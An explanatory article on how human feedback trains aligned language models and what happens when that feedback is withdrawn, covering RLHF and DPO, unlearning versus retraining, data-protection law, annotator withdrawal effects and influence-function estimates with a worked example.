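# Withdrawing Human Feedback Data from Aligned Language Models

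## How human feedback trains a model and what it means to withdraw it

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers first set these weights by training the network to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers therefore train the model further, using people's demonstrations of good answers, choices between answers, or comments on them. This training aims at measurable conduct called alignment behaviour, which includes refusing harmful requests, being honest, and not flattering the user.

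A developer may later have to remove some of that feedback, either because a contributor has a legal right to withdraw it or because a batch was labelled carelessly. Deleting the data doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. If the developer also removes the feedback's influence on the model, the effect on its alignment behaviour depends on how the feedback changed the weights during training.

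### Demonstrations, comparisons and critiques

A demonstration is an answer, written or chosen by a person, that the model learns to imitate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following assistant. About 40 contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts. Training then adjusted the weights of an existing model, GPT-3, to make each word of the written answers more probable given the prompt and the words before it.

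A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two answers and a label saying which answer is better. Such judgements are often easier to collect than well-written answers. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The comparison data covered 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, which roughly limits how well any model could predict an individual's choices.

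Critiques are written feedback on an answer, and they enter training in more than one way. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 7,000 annotators wrote comments of 50 to 250 words on how helpful an answer was, and separate groups then edited answers to follow the comments. The team trained one model to write such feedback and another to apply it. Critiques work much like demonstrations here, except that the feedback model learns to imitate criticism instead of answers.

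Critiques can also train a judge. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preference label. An outside language model turned each human critique into a list of points that a sound evaluation should cover. A second model learned to produce such lists for new pairs of answers, and a third checked whether the judge's own critique covered, omitted or misstated each point. The judge earned a reward for picking the right answer and a further reward for covering the points correctly. The human critiques therefore influenced how the judge was trained on the 48,000 comparisons that had none, and a developer who wanted to withdraw the critiques would have to trace their influence on those comparisons too.

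Much of the feedback in current training comes from models, which limits what published experiments can establish about people. The practice goes back at least to Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who in *Constitutional AI* had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to a short list of written principles, then mixed model-generated labels for harmlessness with human labels for helpfulness. Olmo 3, a recent model family with openly published training data, relies on models even more heavily. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, ran a training pipeline on Olmo 3 with 2.15 million question-and-answer pairs, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the preference stage of Olmo 3 contains 125,000 pairs in which a larger model's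 answer simply counts as better than a smaller model's. A GPT model judged another 125,000, and the remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further imitation training on the preferred answers alone made a reasoning version of the model worse, but training on those answers paired with weaker ones made it better. The useful information was in the contrast between the answers, so withdrawing a comparison is different from withdrawing a demonstration of its winning answer.

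### How a comparison changes the weights

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), comparisons first train a reward model, which gives an answer a numerical score. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the other answer and $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice between two options, sets the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ at

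$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. Training chooses the reward model's weights, $\phi$, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

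where $D$ is the set of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over it. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly by 2 points adds about 0.13 to the average, while a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin adds about 2.13. Mistakes dominate the training.

The model that actually answers users, called the policy, then learns to score well. With $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$, the objective is

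$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed earlier model, usually the one trained on demonstrations. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the policy's answers differ from that model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes the difference. Without the penalty, the policy could learn to give strange answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

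OpenAI trained InstructGPT's policy by reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The contractors' comparisons affected the policy only through the reward model's scores. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* that the standard methods for making a model forget a text do not apply directly to the policy, because a comparison concerns two answers and the policy produces one. Their method changes the reward model first and then retunes the policy.

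Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the intermediate model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution for any given reward. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

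where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that depends on the prompt alone. Because the Bradley-Terry probability uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels, and the comparisons can train the policy itself. Write $h_\theta$ for the part of the reward that remains, computed from the current policy:

$$h_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

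The DPO loss is then the reward-model loss with $h_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Training on each pair adjusts the weights to favour the preferred answer over the other. The adjustment is larger when the current policy ranks the pair wrongly, and it shrinks as the policy comes to rank the pair correctly.

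### Why deleting the record is not enough

That last feature explains why nobody can simply subtract a comparison from a finished model. Suppose two annotators labelled similar pairs, and training used the first annotator's pair before the second's. The policy learned most of what it could from the first pair, so the second changed the weights only a little. Without the first pair, the second would have changed them more. A record's contribution depends on the other data and on when training reached it, and the final weights hold the accumulated result with no separate entry for each person.

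Training in stages also makes withdrawal harder. In the InstructGPT recipe, the model trained on demonstrations was the starting point for both the reward model and the policy, and it served as the fixed reference in the KL penalty. It also generated most of the answers that the contractors later compared. Removing a demonstration therefore affects every later stage, while removing a comparison leaves the demonstration stage unchanged.

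Each record may still leave only a small trace. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 methods for telling whether a given example had been in the training data of their Olmo 3 models. The best scored 0.558 on average, where 0.5 is guessing, and results after the DPO and reinforcement learning stages were close to chance. But the methods were applied to one example at a time. Thousands of records from the same source could still shift a behaviour together, even if no test could detect any one of them.

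### The retrained reference

In machine unlearning research, the target for removal is a model retrained without the removed data. Let $D$ now stand for all the training data and $S$ for the part to be removed, called the forget set. The rest, $D \setminus S$, is the retain set. If $A$ is the training procedure, then $A(D)$ is the original model and $A(D\setminus S)$ is the retrained reference, which the same procedure produces from the retain set alone. For a model aligned with RLHF, $A$ must include every stage that the forget set affected.

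Exact unlearning produces a model with the same statistical distribution as the retrained reference, most simply by retraining. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) describes retraining as the accepted gold standard but often impractical for large models, because it takes so much computation and requires the whole training set. Approximate unlearning uses less computation by editing the original model, for instance by running training in reverse on the forget set, aiming to approximate the retrained reference.

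"Near" has a precise meaning, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take over from earlier work. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so both retraining and unlearning produce a spread of possible models. An unlearning method $U$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every dataset $D$, every forget set $S$ and every set $R$ of possible weights,

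$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta,$$
$$\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]+\delta.$$

With both numbers at zero the two spreads coincide and the unlearning is exact. Small positive values permit small discrepancies.

The definition concerns weights, but it also applies to behaviour, because behaviour follows from weights. If retraining has a 2% chance of yielding a model that refuses fewer than 90% of harmful requests, a method with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$ has at most about a 2.3% chance of yielding such a model. A proven bound would therefore protect alignment behaviour about as well as retraining does. It is hard to know whether a method comes close to retraining because, as Dine, Furon and Faure (2025) observe in *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*, nobody has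 the retrained model in a real deployment. Researchers usually rely on indirect measures instead, such as accuracy on the forget set and on fresh test data.

By convention, the retrained reference also excludes only the records in the forget set and keeps all the others. If the forget set contains one person's demonstrations, the retain set may still contain comparisons between answers from a model that learned from those demonstrations. Retraining on the retain set therefore does not necessarily produce the model that would have existed if the person had never taken part.

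### Removing records or removing a subject

Most papers use the word "unlearning" for two different aims, and Triantafillou and colleagues propose separate names for them. Untraining removes the additional influence of training on particular examples, and its target is the retrained reference. This is what a person who withdraws feedback is asking for. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent, including what the model learned about it from other data. A developer might want this for a model that knows how to make a weapon.

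The difference matters a great deal for refusals. Suppose the forget set contains 500 examples in which the assistant declines to help with fraud, and the retain set contains thousands of other refusals. A retrained model may well still refuse to help with fraud, because it generalises from the remaining examples. If it does, successful untraining must preserve those refusals. A method that made the model comply with the 500 requests would have changed it too much, even if the model seemed to have forgotten the examples thoroughly.

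Triantafillou and colleagues make this precise with a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model gives the expected output for an example after training with it, minus the same probability after training without it. Ordinary examples tend to score low because others like them teach the same thing, while mislabelled and unusual examples score high. An example's influence on the model's outputs for other examples varies separately. Removing a group of records with low scores and little influence on other examples changes almost nothing. Removing records that affect only the model's outputs on themselves changes only those outputs. Alignment behaviour is most at risk when the forget set also supports the model's behaviour on other inputs, as the only examples of some rare kind of harm might.

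There is some evidence that refusals generalise in this way. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to be helpful and trained it on 500 safety examples from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts, alongside 500 ordinary helpful ones. They filtered weapons out of the harassment set and misinformation out of the illegal-acts set. The narrowly trained models still became significantly safer than the starting model, both in general and on the categories they had never trained on. However, a model wrote the safety examples, and the result shows only that narrow training improves on no safety training, not that it matches training on every category.

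For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the held-out group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. This is a small piece of evidence that reward models can learn most of what one group would teach from the other groups, at least among contractors working for one company under the same instructions. The experiment did not test how a policy behaves when trained without one group's feedback.

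Knowledge of facts and texts also survives removal. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted exact copies of them from its training text and retrained from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some of these completions were due to near-duplicates and others to predictable patterns. A stricter filter that also caught partial matches cut the figure to about 1%. The study used general training text, not feedback, but annotators working from shared guidelines also produce near-duplicates.

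### Data effect and method effect

A change in behaviour after a withdrawal can therefore have two sources. The data is gone, and the developer may have used an imperfect method to remove it. Let $B$ be a score for some alignment behaviour, such as the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses. Then

$$B_{\text{unlearned}} - B_{\text{original}} = \underbrace{\big[B_{\text{retrained}} - B_{\text{original}}\big]}_{\text{data effect}} + \underbrace{\big[B_{\text{unlearned}} - B_{\text{retrained}}\big]}_{\text{method effect}}.$$

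The data effect is the change that would occur even with perfect retraining, and the method effect is whatever change the approximate method adds. The equation holds by definition for any score, but the two effects need different remedies. A developer can address a harmful data effect by collecting replacement feedback from people who agree to its use, and a harmful method effect by choosing a better method or paying for retraining.

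In an invented example, a model originally refuses 98% of harmful requests, 96% after retraining without the withdrawn feedback, and 89% after approximate unlearning. The data effect is −2 points and the method effect is −7. A developer who had not retrained a model for comparison would see only the 9-point fall and might well conclude that the withdrawn feedback had been indispensable, even though the unlearning procedure caused most of the fall. The two effects can also have opposite signs and cancel, so an unchanged score can hide a real loss.

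Small data effects are hard to measure. If each of the invented percentages came from a separate sample of 500 requests, the standard error of the 2-point difference would be about 1.1 points, so the data effect could easily be due to chance, while the 7-point method effect would still be clear. Retraining also gives somewhat different models from run to run. A single retrained model is therefore only one draw from the reference distribution, and a careful comparison averages over several. It also needs more than one score, because a model that refuses more harmful requests may also have begun to refuse harmless ones, a problem called over-refusal that requires a separate test to detect.

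## Who can withdraw feedback and how much leaves with them

The data effect depends on which records leave the training set, and several people may have a claim to the same record. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. Users wrote the prompts in those records and contractors supplied the judgements, so either might want to withdraw their contribution. Other companies recruit annotators and sell their work to developers. When such a supplier's contract ends, it may require the developer to stop using everything it delivered.

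Developers also remove feedback on their own initiative, without needing permission. They may do so after finding that annotators favoured some irrelevant feature of the answers, or that someone poisoned the data with labels designed to teach bad behaviour. Influence functions, which estimate how much each label contributed to a behaviour, can help find suspect labels.

A bias that many annotators share is hard to withdraw. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, simulated 60 annotators who on average favoured answers signed with certain kinds of names. The starting model used each kind equally often, but after DPO training on the simulated choices, it signed with the favoured kind 96% of the time. Deleting one annotator's labels would barely have helped, because most of the others leaned the same way. Ferrara and colleagues also prove that, if annotators' assignments overlap and the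 records show who cast each vote, one can work out from the votes how biased each annotator is relative to the others, but not how biased they are on average.

### Consent, erasure and training that has already happened

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to process personal data, such as consent. Article 7(3) lets people withdraw consent at any time. Article 17 gives them a right to erasure on certain grounds, for example when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal basis, or when the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The right has exceptions, including for legal claims and for research that erasure would seriously impair.

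Paid annotators may have a weaker claim than users. A company can process their work under a contract or on the basis of its own "legitimate interests". In either case, there is no consent to withdraw, so the annotator would have to object to the processing or show that another ground applies.

Even where consent was the basis, withdrawing it does not make earlier processing unlawful under Article 7(3) of the GDPR. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, observe that this seems to let a company keep the results of that processing, although a trained model may have memorised some of the data. They propose a stricter standard, under which deletion should leave the company's records, and everything it has sent to others, as if the person had never supplied the data. This goes further than the retrained reference, which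 leaves out only the person's own records, and would also forbid sharing the data in the first place. The GDPR is more lenient about sharing, and requires a company that must erase personal data it has published to take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing copies.

### Whether the right reaches the weights

If a model's weights contain someone's personal data, running the model continues to process that data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because the data may remain "absorbed" in its weights. Under the EDPB's test, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain it through queries,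 by means they might reasonably use. Regulators have to judge this case by case.

A model that learned from someone's preference labels might well pass this test. The methods Zhang and colleagues tried for detecting training examples did little better than chance after the DPO stage. Long demonstrations are a harder case, since a model might reproduce passages from them.

The EDPB's opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. If the developer can show that such a model is now anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it. If personal data remains in the weights, the consequences depend on the circumstances, and regulators may go as far as ordering the developer to erase the model. Withdrawal differs because the training was lawful when it happened. It affects only the stored records unless the weights still contain the person's data, in which case the developer arguably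 needs a new legal basis to keep running the model. The opinion mentions unlearning as an optional safeguard but does not specify how closely a method must match the results of retraining.

Legal scholars had noticed this difficulty earlier. Soh (2021), in *Building Legal Datasets*, advised developers to regenerate anything they had already built when people withdraw consent. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, found no practical way to remove personal data from trained models without considerable expense and environmental harm.

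California gives consumers the right to have a business delete personal information it collected from them. A 2024 amendment clarified that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it, but it remains unclear whether a preference label's influence on a model counts as personal information.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has required companies to delete whole models. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. A 2023 order required Ring, a home-camera company whose staff had watched customers' private videos, to delete models derived from footage it had unlawfully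 reviewed. None of these orders concerned a language model. They were remedies for misconduct, so an annotator cannot demand one simply because of a change of mind.

European law may soon change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed by the European Commission. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). On 17 November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the changes as planned. It also reported on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

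### When a preference label is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A preference label probably relates to the annotator, because it records that person's opinion. In the 2017 case *Nowak*, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were information about both the candidate and the examiner. A critique of a chatbot's answer closely resembles an examiner's comment. If the answer responds to a user's private question, the record may also relate to the user.

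Whether anyone can identify the annotator depends on what the company stores. A file that records only that somebody preferred answer A identifies nobody, but if it also contains a worker number, the firm that pays the workers can look up the name. The Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that coded data of this kind may be personal for the organisation that holds the key without being personal for every recipient. However, Constantin (2026) explains in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the court judged the duty to inform people from the viewpoint of the company that collects the data. A staffing firm might therefore owe its annotators duties that the developer who receives the coded labels does not.

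Removing names does not always make a record anonymous. Project Lily's reviewers do not see usernames, but Constantin notes that they sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier chats and where the user may live.

Removing identifiers can also make withdrawal impossible. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that can show it cannot tell whose data it holds need not erase a person's records unless that person supplies information that identifies the records. An annotator who labelled 800 comparisons two years ago probably could not identify them. Ferrara and colleagues describe MultiPref as one of the few public collections of human comparisons that include annotator identities. In most others, nobody outside the original project could find and remove one person's comparisons.

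### What current opt-outs cover

For chatbot users, the practical way to withdraw is usually a setting. Personal ChatGPT accounts share conversations for training by default. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reported in September that switching this off does not remove earlier chats that were already eligible for training. That is consistent with OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, which applies the opt-out to "new conversations" and does not mention removing older ones.

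The opt-out also has an exception for feedback. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, if a user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, not just the rating.

Users have to delete their chats separately. OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons. For example, it is keeping some user data from April to September 2025 to meet legal obligations.

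A formal erasure request may not change the model's weights either. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes such a request as a way to stop certain personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. An output filter could do this without removing anything the model learned from the person's ratings.

### Why withdrawals are not random samples

How much feedback one person can withdraw varies greatly between datasets. InstructGPT relied on a small team of contractors, while Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in 75 countries for PRISM, a public dataset from 2024. The number of contributors to MultiPref falls between the two. The averages below assume that everyone contributed equally, which is unlikely.

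| Dataset | People | Feedback | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 40 | rankings for 33,000 prompts | 825 prompts (2.5%) |
| MultiPref | 227 | 30,847 judgements, excluding ties | 136 judgements (0.44%) |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 8,011 conversations | 5 conversations (0.07%) |

The loss in one area can be much larger than these overall shares. At least 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, and the rest included at least 20 other languages. If the comparison data had the same mix, those languages averaged at most about 66 prompts each, far fewer than the 825 that an average contractor ranked. A single bilingual contractor could have supplied all the comparisons in one language.

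Suppose a dataset of 10,000 comparisons includes 100 in Swahili, and one annotator labelled 80 of those and 20 in other languages. If that annotator withdraws, the dataset shrinks by 1% but the Swahili portion shrinks by 80%. Deleting 100 comparisons at random would remove only about one in Swahili. An experiment that deletes random records would therefore badly underestimate the loss of data for Swahili users.

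The same can happen with a category of harm if one specialist supplied most of its examples. A model retrained without those examples would have to generalise from other categories, as Del Pinal and colleagues' narrowly trained models did to some extent.

If a group of annotators withdraws its feedback, replacing it with other people's judgements may not restore the model's behaviour. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, modelled how individuals had rated the safety of chatbot conversations and found that demographic groups differed systematically in what they treated as unsafe. Majority voting can hide such differences even before anyone withdraws. Biega and Finck cite studies of personalised recommendations in which using less data reduced overall accuracy only slightly but affected some users and groups more than others.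 Those systems are not language models, but an average safety score could hide a similarly uneven loss.

People's reasons for withdrawing also depend on what they contributed. Cox reports that people often use ChatGPT as a therapist, and users who discussed their mental health have more reason to withdraw than users who asked for recipes. If many people withdrew, the dataset could lose a disproportionate share of the conversations in which a flattering or careless answer does the most damage.

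### How a departure changes the labels that remain

Developers sometimes collect several votes on a comparison and train on the majority choice. A withdrawal can then change labels that nobody asked to remove. If two of three raters prefer answer A and one of those two leaves, the vote is tied 1–1 and the comparison loses its majority label. If both leave, the label reverses. With four raters, a 2–2 tie becomes 2–1 when anyone leaves, so a comparison the developer had excluded may enter the training set.

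When one of three raters leaves, the vote becomes a tie exactly when the other two disagree. If raters agreed 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's contractors did, about 27% of the three-vote comparisons a departing rater had judged would become ties. InstructGPT mostly used one contractor per comparison, so a departure would have deleted comparisons instead of changing their labels. In MultiPref, where each comparison had four raters, an average annotator voted on about 184 of the 10,461 comparisons, or 1.8%.

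A developer who deletes a vote but keeps the majority label it decided has not removed the vote's influence. Before retraining, the developer has to recount the remaining votes, which is possible only if they were stored separately.

Removing certain annotators can substantially change a dataset's labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Some annotators gave very different scores to prompts with the same meaning. One scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

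The flips were so common because the inconsistent annotators were also more lenient. The more consistent half of annotators gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so filtering made the labels stricter. This may be partly due to the scale, since someone who scores every dangerous prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

The 18.6% figure does not predict the effect of an ordinary withdrawal. The researchers removed raters based on a trait linked to leniency, and they report the figure for small groups, where each person's score carries more weight. They also leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. But if the most consistent raters withdrew, the remaining labels would probably shift towards leniency, and a model retrained on them might refuse fewer harmful requests. A developer could not easily predict this shift from the profiles of those who left, because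 Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in their consistency.

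## Estimating what the withdrawn feedback contributed

Retraining on the retain set would show the data effect of a withdrawal. Before paying to retrain, a developer may want to know whether the withdrawal is likely to weaken refusals and which behaviours to test most carefully. Data attribution can estimate the data effect from the existing model. Many attribution methods build on influence functions, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s.

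### The influence of one comparison

Suppose a reward model has trained on $n$ comparisons. Let $\ell_i(\phi)$ be its loss on comparison $i$, so that $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the average of these losses. Now give comparison $i$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ and retrain:

$$\hat\phi(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\phi\big[\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)+\varepsilon\,\ell_i(\phi)\big].$$

Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the original reward model. Setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$ cancels comparison $i$ and gives the model retrained without it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

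$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_R(\hat\phi(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\phi(\varepsilon))=0.$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$ shows how fast the weights move:

$$\frac{d\hat\phi}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\phi).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}_R$, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse shrinks an example's effect in directions where many other comparisons constrain the weights.

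The developer cares about a behaviour, not the weights themselves. Let $f(\phi)$ be the reward model's loss on a validation set, for example one in which trusted annotators preferred refusals to harmful answers. By the chain rule, the influence of comparison $i$ on that loss is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(i)=-\nabla f(\hat\phi)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\phi),$$

and removing the comparison should change $f$ by about $-\mathcal{I}_f(i)/n$. A positive influence marks a comparison that makes the validation loss worse. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use this formula to find biased labels. The formula needs a gradient, so a simple count of refusals cannot serve as $f$, and developers have to use a smooth substitute such as the loss.

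For a preference comparison, the last factor has a simple form. With $\Delta_i=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$ for the difference in scores,

$$\nabla\ell_i=-\sigma(-\Delta_i)\,\nabla\Delta_i.$$

The factor $\sigma(-\Delta_i)$ is largest for pairs that the model ranks wrongly, so comparisons that contradict the rest of the data tend to have large influence. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives the equivalent formula for DPO, where the policy's implied reward replaces $r$.

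### A worked example with ten comparisons

A simple example is a reward model with a single weight $w$, equal to the safe answer's score minus the unsafe answer's score. It trains on ten comparisons, eight favoring the safe answer and two favoring the unsafe one. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed proportion, so the trained model predicts that the safe answer wins with probability 0.80, which gives $w=\ln 4\approx 1.386$.

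One annotator then withdraws three of the eight comparisons that favoured the safe answer. Retraining on the five that remain and the two that favoured the other answer gives $w=\ln 2.5=0.916$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.714 that the safe answer is preferred.

The influence estimate uses only the original model. Each comparison for the safe answer has gradient $-(1-0.8)=-0.2$, and the Hessian is $0.8\times0.2=0.16$. Removing three comparisons should therefore shift $w$ by

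$$\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{3\times(-0.2)}{0.16}=-0.375,$$

which gives $w=1.011$ and a probability of 0.733. The estimate has the right direction but captures only 80% of the real shift in $w$. The same calculation for other withdrawals shows how the error grows:

| Safe votes withdrawn | $w$ after retraining | Probability after retraining | Estimated $w$ | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
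| 1 of 8 | 1.253 | 0.778 | 1.261 | 0.779 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.916 | 0.714 | 1.011 | 0.733 |
| 6 of 8 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.636 | 0.654 |
| 8 of 8 | falls without limit | approaches 0 | 0.386 | 0.595 |

If all eight comparisons are withdrawn, the only remaining evidence favours the unsafe answer, yet the influence estimate still ranks the safe answer higher. The formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, even though the withdrawn comparisons contributed much of that curvature. A Newton correction addresses this error by recalculating the curvature without them.

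### Why large withdrawals and deep networks cause trouble

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions to modern machine learning. According to the paper, the estimate approaches the result of retraining without one example when the weights minimise the training loss and the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Koh and Liang found that the estimates could still be useful when these conditions failed. But *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) later reported fairly accurate estimates for shallow networks and often erroneous ones for deeper networks.

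When the training loss has no single lowest point, the result of training depends on where it starts. Bae, Ng and colleagues explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that the influence estimate is closer to retraining from the finished weights than to retraining from the beginning. But the retrained reference starts from a model that has never trained on the withdrawn feedback. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues add in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) that the weights from training with and without the feedback diverge, so the estimate becomes less predictive the longer training continues, even if nothing in the training is random.

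Estimating influence is also harder when many records are removed at once. The usual method adds up the records' individual influences, which ignores any overlap in what the model learns from similar comparisons.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how well influence functions predict the effect of removing groups of training examples on a logistic regression model, a simple model with a convex loss. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, and mostly chose similar examples to make the estimates fail. The predicted and actual effects still ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the predictions usually understated the effects, often by a wide margin.

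Koh and colleagues also prove that this pattern need not hold, by constructing groups whose predicted and actual effects have opposite signs. When the removed examples are all copies of one example, the underestimate is worst if few of the remaining examples resemble it. If an annotator who supplied most of a dataset's Swahili comparisons withdrew them, few similar examples might remain, and a developer would probably underestimate the loss.

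One of their case studies examined real contributors, the crowdworkers who wrote the examples in MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The rank correlation between workers' predicted and actual effects was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict their influence, and workers who improved performance on some genres lowered it on others.

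Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for how the members of a group act together. Write $u_S$ for the sum of $H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$ over the forget set and $H_f$ for the Hessian of $f$. Their estimate of the change is

$$\frac{1}{n}\nabla f^{\top}u_S+\frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S.$$

The first part is the usual sum, and the second accounts for the curvature of $f$. In the ten-comparison example, with $f$ as the probability of the safe answer, the first part alone predicts 0.740 after three withdrawals, and the second lowers this to 0.733. The remaining gap to 0.714 comes from the error in estimating $w$, which the second part does not correct.

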